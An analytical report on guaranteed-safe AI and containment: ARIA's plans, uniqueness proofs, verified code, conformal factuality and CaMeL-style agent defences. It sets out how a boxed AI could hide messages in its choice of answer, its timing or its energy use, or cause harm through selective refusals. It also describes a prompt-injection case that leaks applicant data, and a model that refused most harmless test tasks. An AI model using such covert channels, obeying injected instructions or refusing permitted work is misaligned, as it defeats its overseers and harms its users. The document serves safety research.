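ARIA then moved the applications to cybersecurity and cancelled a planned call for projects in physical domains, though existing projects would be completed. It explained that progress in AI had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that high-risk AI with both harmful and beneficial uses might not become openly available. Once such AI was openly available, a safer interface would be one option among several, and the people most likely to cause harm would have no reason to choose it.

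Ammann had taken over as director by the time she published the new plan in May 2026. There Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Her list of possible applications has seven groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Software | Cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels, compilers |
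| Distributed and parallel systems | Scheduling with strict time limits, copies of a database that must agree |
| Hardware | Processors, memory, firmware |
| Control of physical systems | Medical devices, aircraft, water treatment, robots near people |
| Operational decisions | Energy dispatch, airspace management, vaccine supply, hospital triage |
| Scientific and public-interest modelling | Epidemics, climate, clinical trials |
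| Data integration | Health records, scientific knowledge bases |

None of the entries is a general assistant, and none covers tutoring, everyday writing or personal advice. Hospital triage is the closest to advising people, but its specification can be about queues, such as a maximum wait for patients with chest pain. Ammann looks for applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year when mature, and she expects the most important ones to come from other teams after the programme ends in late 2027.

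She is also cautious about climate science, epidemiology and economics, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. She suggests that verifiers in these fields may have to check whether the parts of a model are consistent with each other, since they cannot show that the model is correct. This is much weaker than a guarantee about effects, and the aim is not to certify an AI to act on its own. If a model of a national epidemic may only allow a consistency check, a model of one person's career is unlikely to allow more.

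Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the modelling and proving without people having to trust them blindly, but how much they help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. The programme therefore monitors whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves. Even the narrow form of the approach benefits from progress on alignment, which Dalrymple called a prerequisite for chatbots.

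### Dalrymple turns to alignment

Dalrymple became technical adviser, and on 1 April 2026 he announced a research direction of his own. He gave his reasons in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a later interview with Labenz. He said all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that researchers would develop a method for using AI safely, and that international coordination would make every developer with enough computing power follow it or an equivalent. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that China had a huge project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines. Dalrymple concluded that a general slowdown was no longer realistic, because Chinese leaders could reasonably believe the project would work.

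In 2022 he had predicted that his scheme would take five to ten years, or until 2027 to 2032, but he now thought it would already have to be ready to defend against a dangerous superintelligence. He still believed the method could work technically wherever people can reliably audit what counts as a hazard. ARIA's world-modelling tools were on schedule but would not be usable until the end of 2027.

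The system he described as technically possible is very unlike an assistant. People would give the contained AI a problem written in the language of the world model, such as designing a mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency, and it would return a solution and a proof. Nobody would talk to it, because he expects that a conversation with a hostile superintelligence would end badly however secure its container. He estimated that problems with only one provable answer account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. This estimate does not revise the growth figure he promised in 2024, because an application can have an agreed specification without having a unique answer.

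Meanwhile he had become more hopeful about the models themselves. He had worked on alignment years earlier at Oxford but gave up because he could not find a way to turn wisdom into a training signal. Since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, he had questioned new models to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought they were not until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 changed his mind. By 2026 he put the chance that AI would end in disaster for humanity below 5 per cent.

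Dalrymple also cites experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code then behaves badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Hitler. He takes this as evidence that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so that training on almost any virtue should improve the rest. He wants companies to let a model judge its own outputs wisely, and to rely less on automatic tests that it can pass by cheating. The experiments support the idea that one kind of bad behaviour spreads to others. They are weaker evidence that good behaviour would spread as dependably to rare and difficult situations, where a guarantee would be most useful.

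Dalrymple calls his evidence about the models' wisdom "radically empirical" and admits that he cannot pass it on to others. He invites people to question the models for themselves. This differs greatly from the 2024 paper, which required arguments that outsiders could check.

Labenz pressed Dalrymple on a model that betrays its user once in a thousand long tasks. Dalrymple answered that AIs should work in groups. If each of 20 AIs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, he said, a majority will never defect. The arithmetic is sound if the failures are independent, since the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is then about 2 in 10^28. But if one flaw affects all 20 at once, the chance is one in a thousand per day, or about 31 per cent over a year. When Labenz raised the problem of shared failures, Dalrymple said he thought that giving the AIs different system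 prompts (standing instructions) was probably enough, and that using models with different training would be better still. Copies of one model with different instructions still share most of their training, so researchers would have to measure how independent they are.

In 2024, Dalrymple held that highly capable chatbots would be safe only after somebody solved ambitious alignment. He has not withdrawn this concession, and he is now working on ambitious alignment. But he no longer expects such systems to remain unavailable to the public until it is solved.

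### Do advocates change the scope to suit the argument?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, took part in the workshop where the authors drafted the 2024 paper, and they offered him co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates mean "well-understood closed domains, excluding e.g. natural language" when they argue that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He granted that the two claims often come from different people.

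Ammann wrote in her post that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate high-assurance safety guarantees. She also wrote that the guaranteed-safe approach is not promising for chatbots. The most capable systems that AI companies sell are general assistants, so her two statements together imply that developers should have to provide a guarantee that the approach probably cannot give for their main product.

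The statements are compatible if one adds the premise that systems above the threshold should not talk to the public at all. The demand for a guarantee then works like a licensing requirement. Regulators can refuse to license a reactor whose builders cannot show that it is safe, even if they do not know how to make every reactor safe. Hatfield-Dodds was right that advocates often left the premise out, but Dalrymple stated it in his 2024 reply, and Ammann came close when she wrote that such systems may not be safe to interact with directly.

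A second commenter, who had spent part of a PhD on program synthesis (automatically writing programs from specifications), asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter said that if the real proposal was not to build such AI, Ammann should say so. If the proposal was to use the AI only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers, the commenter wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work that would be. Neither Ammann nor Dalrymple has offered a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple later gave a figure of 5 to 12 per cent, which answers the question about tasks with unique answers.

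The objection became stronger once highly capable assistants went on sale, because a method that excludes conversation cannot make them safe, however well it works elsewhere. Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still agree to reserve the most capable models for vetted organisations. Such an agreement would reduce misuse by limiting who can use the models, but it would not show that conversations with them are safe for those who still have access.

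Ammann's 2026 plan largely avoids this criticism because she makes a narrower case for its importance. She wants to secure the software and infrastructure that AI-assisted attackers could target, and she no longer presents the gatekeeper as the way all powerful AI should operate. But this leaves the programme without a proposal for making a general assistant safe.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach vaporware and asked for a working demonstration. He thought it laughable to claim that anyone could build sound models precise enough to be useful. The verified software components that survived attack on real machines are evidence against him, although people built them with enormous effort and without modern AI. His doubt still stands for physical systems with people in them. ARIA's remaining projects may produce some evidence, but ARIA gave up a good opportunity to answer him when it cancelled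 the call for physical applications.

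## How much work has only one provably correct answer?

Dalrymple's figure of 5 to 12 per cent of GDP applies to the strictest version of guaranteed-safe AI, in which an untrusted AI in a sealed computer receives only tasks with one correct answer. The AI must prove to a checking program that its answer is correct and that no other answer would be. It can then affect what people receive only by choosing whether to give that answer or decline.

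The proof of uniqueness is needed because an AI can hide a message in a correct answer. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described this problem in his 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which compares a hostile AI to a genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter. The filter might let through only a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, but the genie could still encode a threat in the proof. A companion essay, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, makes the more general point that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide.

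### Counting the hidden choice

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a coin toss. Suppose a task has *k* acceptable answers and the AI picks one. An accomplice outside the box could number the answers from 1 to *k* in a way that the AI can predict. The AI could then send the number 37 by picking answer 37. Since *b* bits can distinguish 2^*b* numbers, the choice carries at most log₂(*k*) bits. The AI can also decline to answer, which raises the limit to log₂(*k* + 1). With only one acceptable answer, the limit is log₂(2), or one bit.

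Suppose an engineer asks for a metal bracket and leaves 50 details open, each with two acceptable options, such as a rounded or a square corner. If the details are independent, 2^50 acceptable designs, about 1.1 quadrillion, pass the check. The AI's choice among them can carry 50 bits of information. Computers usually store a plain letter in eight bits, so this is about six characters, enough for a short password. A thousand such designs could carry more than 6,000 characters, or roughly two pages of text.

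The limit depends only on the number of acceptable answers, so the engineer doesn't need to guess what the AI might hide or where. The limit holds even if the AI is much cleverer than the people inspecting its work.

Requiring a single correct answer also limits choices that matter in themselves. If the eleven nurses on the hospital rota have identical contracts, any of them can swap their whole month with any other. Each valid rota therefore has about 40 million versions that all obey the rest rules, and picking one is a 25-bit choice. An AI that makes this choice decides who works at Christmas.

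The AI could hide a message in the proof, since most theorems have many possible proofs, so people should not read it. A program can check the proof inside the box and then delete it. The AI might still exploit a bug in the checker, like the one in Lean.

### Fifty tiebreakers for a face mask

Most engineering problems have many good solutions, so people have to narrow them down to one. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described how people could do this for the face mask by ranking perhaps 50 further criteria below the required cost, weight and efficiency. These would be criteria they hardly care about, such as the smoothest surface or the most uniform curvature. The AI must find the design that comes first under the whole list and prove that no other design ties with it.

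The list works like football tie-breakers, where goals scored matter only if teams are level on both points and goal difference. Each criterion applies only to the designs that tied on all the earlier ones. If each of 50 criteria halved the number of remaining designs, they would reduce the 2^50 brackets to one.

Real criteria don't divide the options so evenly. If a mask has 100 measurements and each can take any of 1,000 values, the AI has almost 1,000 bits of choice. An exact definition of "smoothest" might settle most of these measurements, but the specification must also say how to round the numbers for the factory, or the AI could choose to round up or down. The order of the tiebreakers matters too. If low weight comes before cost, the selected mask could cost ten times as much and save only a milligram. Properties that people care about are therefore better written as fixed limits,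 with tiebreakers used only to choose among the masks that meet them.

Sometimes the surplus choice is easy to remove. An AI listing the 20 parts of a machine could put them in any order, which gives it 61 bits of choice. If the order doesn't matter, a simple program can remove that choice by sorting the list alphabetically before anyone sees it.

In other cases uniqueness makes the proof much harder. A driver can check in a minute that a delivery route visits all 20 stops. To prove that the route is the shortest, the AI has to rule out about 61 quadrillion alternatives. Good algorithms can do this for 20 stops without listing every route, but the work can grow very quickly as tasks get larger. Dalrymple's scheme leaves this work to the AI, which he assumes is superintelligent.

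Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a weaker condition, limiting the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning the average number of bits it can carry. If the engineer settles 47 of the bracket's 50 details, eight designs remain and the choice carries at most three bits. Dalrymple has suggested that about two bits a day might be acceptable, and at that rate the AI would need 25 days to send its six characters.

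If far too many correct answers remain, Dalrymple would require the AI's answer to be statistically close to a random draw from all of them. A random draw carries no message from the AI, because the AI didn't choose it.

The limit has to apply to each possible answer separately, however, not only on average. Suppose one acceptable design in a million is dangerous. If the AI's choices may differ from a random draw by one bit on average (in relative entropy, the standard measure of such differences), it could choose a dangerous design about 7 per cent of the time, and choose at random otherwise, without breaking the rule. If the one-bit limit applies to every answer, no design can be more than twice as likely as in a random draw, so the chance of a dangerous one is at most two in a million.

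### Harm from a unique answer

Dalrymple argues that a unique answer gives the AI no power, because the AI can only provide or withhold it, and withholding it does no harm. The argument is convincing about hidden messages, but the answer itself may be harmful.

Suppose none of the 50 criteria forbids mask fibres that damage the lungs, and the mask that best meets them all sheds such fibres. The proof would be valid and the answer unique, but everyone who wore the mask would be at risk. Christiano raised the same problem when he imagined that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. Requiring a unique answer stops the AI from picking out a rare harmful one, but it does not help when the specification leads to a harmful answer.

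An AI can also do damage by refusing tasks. If a team submits ten specifications and the AI notices that one omits a hazard, it can answer that one and decline the other nine. Its choices to answer or decline convey at most ten bits, one for each task, but they determine which project goes ahead. A refusal tonight would also disrupt a hospital that relies on the AI for tomorrow's rota.

Christiano's 2010 scheme also had a problem with refusals. He wanted to extract a long answer through yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a solution that begins with 0, then whether there is one that begins with 01. To say yes, a genie had to show the filter a real solution. But a genie could falsely say no to steer the search towards a different solution. Christiano tried to prevent this by threatening to destroy any genie that said no. Readers objected that one genie might accept destruction so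 that a later one could pass on a harmful answer, and he added a note saying that the scheme does not work at all. A proof of uniqueness avoids this weakness, because refusals can delay the answer but cannot change it.

An answer's arrival time can also carry information. If the answer can arrive at any second within ten minutes, its 600 possible arrival times can encode about nine bits. Christiano's remedy was to release every result after exactly ten minutes. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* added that an AI might vary its energy use between questions, and that researchers who study its internal workings might read a message in them.

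The same commenter suggested that the one-bit rule contains a crude model of human psychology, in which people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, *N*. This would partly answer the demand for a sound model, since the designers would need to know only *N*. But the commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for *N*. It probably also depends on the period over which the bits arrive, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 in a year.

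### Where the 5 to 12 per cent comes from

In the same conversation with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple introduced his estimate with "I guess". He said the share was a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) projects world output of about 126.3 trillion dollars for 2026 at market exchange rates. If Dalrymple's estimate applies to the whole world, the tasks are worth between 6.3 and 15.2 trillion dollars a year. Dalrymple did not name a country, and the share could be quite different in a farming economy than in one based on finance.

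He also gave no method. The transcript is machine-generated and may contain errors, according to the website. The episode's written notes give the same range, so it is unlikely to be a transcription error unless the notes were based on the transcript.

It is also unclear what the percentage counts. A company that sells masks pays for design, materials, machines, labour and transport. The design might have a unique answer, but it accounts for a small part of the company's contribution to GDP. Counting only the design work would give a much lower figure than counting the whole output of every industry that uses such designs. Dalrymple says these tasks "generate" the output, which could mean either.

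The estimate is also about what would be possible given enough time. Dalrymple thinks that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, would have to audit the scientific models on which the proofs rest. Paying 100,000 scientists 100,000 dollars a year each would cost 10 billion dollars a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the lower estimate. The limited number of experts in each field would be a bigger obstacle, and the audit would not supply the specifications and tiebreakers for individual tasks.

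A more reliable estimate would start with a list of the tasks in each occupation. Several people would independently judge whether each task could have a specification that only one answer satisfies, and the researchers would weight the results by wages. They would also publish the cases where the judges disagreed, since these would probably explain much of the width of the range.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on using neural networks to write formally verified code, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right, better AI should make more tasks suitable for verified software, though this doesn't imply a share of GDP. Verified software has to meet its specification, but it doesn't have to be the only program that does. Tegmark's approach could therefore cover more work than Dalrymple's strictest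 version, but it would leave the AI more freedom to hide things in the code.

### Why this is not a share of AI use

GDP measures the market value of what people produce. It leaves out the personal conversations that make up most ChatGPT use, however helpful they are, but it can include a single engineering design worth millions.

Even at work, the share of value a type of task produces is a poor guide to its share of requests. Suppose every paid task became one request to an AI, and tasks with only one correct answer produced 12 per cent of the value. If each were worth 100 times as much as the average other task, they would make up about one request in 730. If each were worth a tenth as much, they would make up 58 per cent of requests. Dalrymple's estimate is compatible with either share, because he gave no information about the value of individual tasks.

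Most everyday requests have more than one correct answer. A letter of condolence with 20 places where either of two words would do equally well has about a million acceptable versions, even if nothing else in it changes. A request for a story is harder still to pin down, because the reader usually wants something they could not have specified. Translation also allows many correct answers, as does most programming, since two correct programs can differ in every line.

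People could give any of these tasks a single correct answer by asking for the acceptable reply that comes first in alphabetical order, but they would need an exact definition of "acceptable". If an acceptable condolence letter were defined as one that is "under 100 words and includes the word *sorry*", the first in alphabetical order would be a string of *a*'s followed by *sorry*. Tiebreakers work for the mask because the fixed limits already guarantee a decent mask. A letter has no such limits, so the tiebreakers would determine what it says.

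Advice can also be harmful when it is only one bit long, as when an AI tells the woman who is thinking of resigning to stay or leave. One bit is harmless when a task has only one provably correct answer, because the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. But nobody can prove which answer is right for her, so an AI that controls that bit could decide whether she keeps her job.

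## Which everyday uses can already carry a formal guarantee?

Few everyday requests have a single provable answer, but a guarantee can still cover a task with many acceptable answers if a machine can check the AI's answer. Researchers have built such checks for computer programs, mathematics, advice based on written rules, and the actions of agents. For factual answers, they have a statistical method that limits the error rate. Each of these methods leaves part of what the user wanted unproved.

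### Programs with proofs

Most people who get a program from an AI describe what they want in ordinary language and try out the result. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tests a stricter method, in which the AI receives a formal specification, an exact statement of what must be true of the program's inputs and outputs. The AI must return a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result.

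One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. According to the specification, if the inputs contain only 0s and 1s then so does the output, and the output's value is the sum of the inputs' values. The proof has to cover every pair of numbers, however long the lists.

The team assembled about 10,900 usable tasks in three proof languages. In Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs), an automatic solver completes most of the proof, and the AI adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the AI must write more of the proof itself. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried the tasks. They usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after a failure. A separate script rejected known ways of cheating, such as a command that makes the checker assume whatever remains to be proved.

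| Proof language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model, per cent | Solved by at least one model, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,330 | 67.5 | 82.2 |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9 | 26.8 |

The table leaves out about 4,000 more Lean tasks, which have weaker specifications. At least one model solved 42 per cent of those.

The choice of language mattered a lot, even for the same exercises. HumanEval is a set of about 160 short programming problems, and at least one model solved 93 per cent of them in Dafny, 26 per cent in Verus and 8 per cent in Lean. The models could usually write the program but failed on the proof. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean lags mainly because models have learned it from mathematical proofs, with few software examples.

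These results are for 2025 models, and progress has been fast. On an older test, which asks the AI to add missing hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score by a single model rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent a little over a year later. But most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success became less likely as solutions got longer.

Work in 2026 has started to move beyond verifying isolated functions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) tests AI on the vericoding benchmark, for breadth, and on completing or repairing Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. In *Containment Verification*, two Claude models wrote the specification and proofs for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million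 tokens, which is expensive for a small program but much cheaper than months of work by a specialist.

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. In about 9 per cent the specification was too weak, and in another 15 per cent it was a poor translation from a different language. So nearly a quarter of the inspected programs had a valid proof of something other than what was intended. Language models had both made and reviewed the translations. A user who cannot read Dafny would depend on the same kind of translation.

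Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicate photos from a library. An obvious specification is that no two remaining photos are identical, but a program that deletes every photo provably meets it. A better specification adds that at least one copy of every original picture must remain. The program may still keep the copy in a folder of old backups and delete the one in the wedding album. It will also treat a photo and a slightly smaller version of it as different pictures. The user can rule out each of these problems, but has to think of it first.

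An AI that writes its own specification can also leave it empty by accident. The safety rules in *Containment Verification* came from a general template, which had no field that matched what one program did. When the model could read that program's code, it left the template's field blank. A rule of the form "every recorded action is permitted" then held trivially because nothing was ever recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic checks designed to catch poor ones.

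Programming is a small part of ordinary chat, and few programming requests come with a formal specification. Verified code could cover more of them if assistants drafted the specification, explained it in plain words, and asked the user about cases like the wedding album before writing code.

### Mathematics checked by machine

The answer to a well-posed mathematical question is a theorem. The AI can write both the statement and the proof in Lean, so the reader has to trust Lean's kernel but not the AI's reasoning.

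AI systems have become good at writing Lean proofs. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which in August 2025 proved 78 per cent of the past olympiad problems that people had translated into Lean, and more than half of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 99.6 per cent on MiniF2F, a set of easier competition problems on which the best score in mid-2024 was about 50 per cent.

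Much new mathematics by AI still comes without a machine-checked proof. For example, only some of the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 have formal proofs. When a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and uses the standard definitions. Without one, they have to follow the whole argument.

Even a short statement can be mistranslated into formal language. Suppose a pupil asks whether subtracting one whole number from another can ever give a negative number. The AI might express the question with Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), where subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean would then accept a proof that the result is never negative, and the AI could tell the pupil "no, never". But the pupil meant ordinary subtraction, in which 3 − 5 is −2. A mathematician would notice the mistake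 by reading one line, but the pupil probably wouldn't know what to look for.

Ordinary software can already check most of the arithmetic that people bring to an assistant. A proof can guarantee the final answer to a school exercise, but a pupil who wants to know why her method failed needs an explanation she can follow. A machine can check the mathematical steps in an explanation if somebody formalizes them, but it can't prove that she will understand the explanation.

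### Advice based on written rules

For questions about written rules, such as a refund policy or the conditions for a benefit, a specification already exists, but in ordinary language. Several research systems use a language model to translate the rules into logic, then check answers or actions against the translation.

Before a chatbot goes into use, *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a language model to turn the chatbot's written safety policy into a list of relevant facts and a set of logical rules that combine them. The facts include whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused to answer. Once the chatbot is running, the system establishes these facts for each request and reply and applies the rules to determine the outcome.

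Because the verdict follows from the facts by logic, someone who disagrees with it can find the rule responsible and change it. But logic cannot decide whether a request was harmful. A model or a person has to make that judgment, which is usually the difficult part.

*interwhen* (2026) checks the steps of an agent that has to follow a company's policy. If a rule limits how a shop may pay refunds, for example, the system creates a small program that checks the order, the original payment method and the refund's destination. This program runs whenever the agent tries to cancel an order. To make the program reliable, a language model first specifies the rule in Lean, then writes the program with a proof that it meets the specification. If the proof fails, the model receives feedback and tries again.

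The proof rules out bugs in the checking program, but it can't show that the specification matches the shop's policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how often translating a policy into formal rules goes wrong. Its system turns written policies about who may see which records into Rego, a language for such rules. Without extra checks, the generated rules left out a required ownership condition, such as "their own records", 60 per cent of the time, and a status condition, such as "pending", 44 per cent of the time.

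A mistake in translating a policy into formal rules can be serious. If a clinic's policy lets patients read their own prescriptions and the translation drops "their own", every patient may be able to read everyone's prescriptions. A verifier could then prove that the clinic's software obeys the formal rules, even though it violates the clinic's policy.

The remedy was a simple program outside the language model that searches the original policy for phrases such as "their own" and reports an error if the generated rules have no matching condition. This reduced both kinds of omission to zero on the test data. It works for omissions that somebody has anticipated and that leave a recognizable phrase in the text. A policy that gives access to "the treating doctor" also limits who may read a record, but a search for "their own" would not find that limit.

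To check a chatbot's advice, the system must translate the conversation as well as the policy. Suppose a shop accepts unopened goods within 30 days, and a customer writes, "I got it on the 3rd and only tried it once." If the chatbot replies that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, the checker can reject the reply for contradicting the policy, without any information about the customer. If the chatbot replies "yes, you can return it", the result depends on whether "got" means bought or received, and whether an item tried once counts as unopened.

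Errors in these readings add up. If the system needs four facts and has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it gets all four right only about 81 per cent of the time. A lawyer can audit the translated policy once and the shop can use it for years, but nobody audits the reading of each customer's message. The guarantee is therefore more dependable for what the chatbot says the rules are than for how they apply to a particular person.

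Few people in the Australian study asked about their country's rules. A company's customer-service chatbot probably receives a far higher share of rule-based questions, but studies of ChatGPT do not include those conversations.

### Factual answers with a known error rate

People ask ChatGPT for information far more often than for code or calculations, but logic alone can't establish when a singer was born or whether a museum is open on Mondays. For such questions, the available method is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence estimates into a bound on its error rate.

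Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied conformal prediction to chatbots in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their system splits an answer into claims and scores each one by how likely it is to be true. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a new answer. In the most successful version, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that repeat it.

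The threshold comes from calibration questions, for which people have checked every claim in the model's answers. For each question, the team finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. If the highest-scoring false claim in an answer scores 3, the threshold for that question is just above 3.

Suppose developers have 99 calibration questions and want at most 10 per cent of answers to contain a false claim. They sort the 99 thresholds from smallest to largest and use the 90th. In general, for *n* questions and an error rate α, they use the threshold in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

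The method works if the next user's question comes from the same source as the 99. Nobody knows the new question's required threshold, but if all 100 thresholds were put in order, it would be equally likely to fall in any position. In 90 of the 100 positions, it is no higher than the threshold the developers chose, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance of an answer with no false claims is therefore at least 90 per cent.

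The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then have to be so high that the filter deleted nearly everything. Good scores let the filter keep true claims.

Very strict guarantees need a lot of data. The rule works only if the permitted error rate, α, is at least 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of checked questions. A 1 per cent error rate requires at least 99 checked questions, and one error in a million would require 999,999. For most subjects, nobody will pay people to check nearly a million answers.

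Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, only about 30 per cent of its answers had no false claims. Filtering raised this to 80 per cent and kept about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from 78 to 93 per cent and removed about a quarter of the claims. The samples were small, and when the researchers repeatedly split the data into halves for calibration and testing, the results varied around the target with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

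The guarantee applies to the average failure rate over all questions. If four-fifths of the questions are about famous people and the filter fails on 2.5 per cent of them, it can fail on 40 per cent of the questions about obscure people and still meet an overall target of 10 per cent. A user who asks mostly about obscure people would then see a failure rate well above 10 per cent.

The guarantee also covers only claims that the checkers counted as false. Mohri and Hashimoto's checkers labeled claims factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and subjective claims were accepted along with factual ones. This is reasonable for a biography, but if the woman who is thinking of resigning were told "you would be happier elsewhere", the checkers could label that claim subjective, and it would count as correct whatever happened to her.

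Deleting claims can also make an answer less useful. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, including a blues musician and an American football player. The filtered answer described only the musician, so it would not help someone asking about the football player. In mathematics, removing one step can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

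In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the usefulness and reliability of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives relevant documents along with the question. They point out that an empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. If half of all answers are empty and 90 per cent of the others are correct, the system therefore meets a 95 per cent target. In their experiments, strict targets did lead to many empty answers.

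They also broke the assumption that future questions resemble the calibration questions. In one experiment, they chose the threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from a different model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, with the largest drop in mathematics. The new answers' thresholds were no longer equally likely to fall in any position, so the 90-in-100 argument didn't apply.

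In another experiment, the researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and reliability dropped sharply. They could restore it by adding enough false claims to the calibration data, but then the filter left many more answers empty. Developers would also have to know in advance how many plausible errors their model would make.

This is a serious problem for a general-purpose assistant. Its users ask about new events, its developer replaces the model every few months, and some people deliberately look for questions that it gets wrong. These all change the mix of questions or answers. A developer could recalibrate often, and a service that answers similar questions every day, such as a library's enquiry desk, could probably keep its guarantee valid. Scoring claims need not take much computation, since Chen and colleagues found that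 small models specialized in comparing a claim with a document often did it as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But these models compare claims with a source, so the filtered answer can be no more accurate than the source.

### Assistants that act

An agent with access to email, files and a calendar can do harm even if its user asks for something harmless. A common attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions, such as "forward the user's bank statements", in a web page or email that the agent will read. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

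Google DeepMind's 2025 design, CaMeL, prevents the text from adding actions to the agent's plan. It uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps, such as finding the meeting notes, summarizing them and sending the summary to a colleague. The second reads the notes and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

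An instruction hidden in the notes therefore cannot add a step, though it may influence which planned steps the program takes if the plan has branches. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds however persuasive the hidden text is, as long as the interpreter works as intended.

Security rules can also protect the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives examples from FIDES, a related system. One rule lets an agent act only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. Another lets the agent send a message only to people who may read its contents, and blocks the message if it contains a link from an untrusted source.

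All this restricts what an agent can do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's designers, measured the effect on task completion in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They adapted AgentDojo, a test with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, so that a main agent passes work to specialized agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. In the third column, each agent uses CaMeL separately, and in the last column, a stricter version also controls what the agents send to each other.

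| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resemble known security tests. Of the other 45, it completed 91 per cent without CaMeL and 84 per cent with either version of CaMeL.

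Most failures happened because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If the meeting notes are in a different folder, an ordinary agent looks there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan allowed for it. Stronger models generally write better plans and lose fewer tasks, so these losses may continue to shrink.

The stricter version exists because a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent has its own guarantee. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on the messaging service Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email those details to an outside address. The main agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the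 email. The team's solution passes trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

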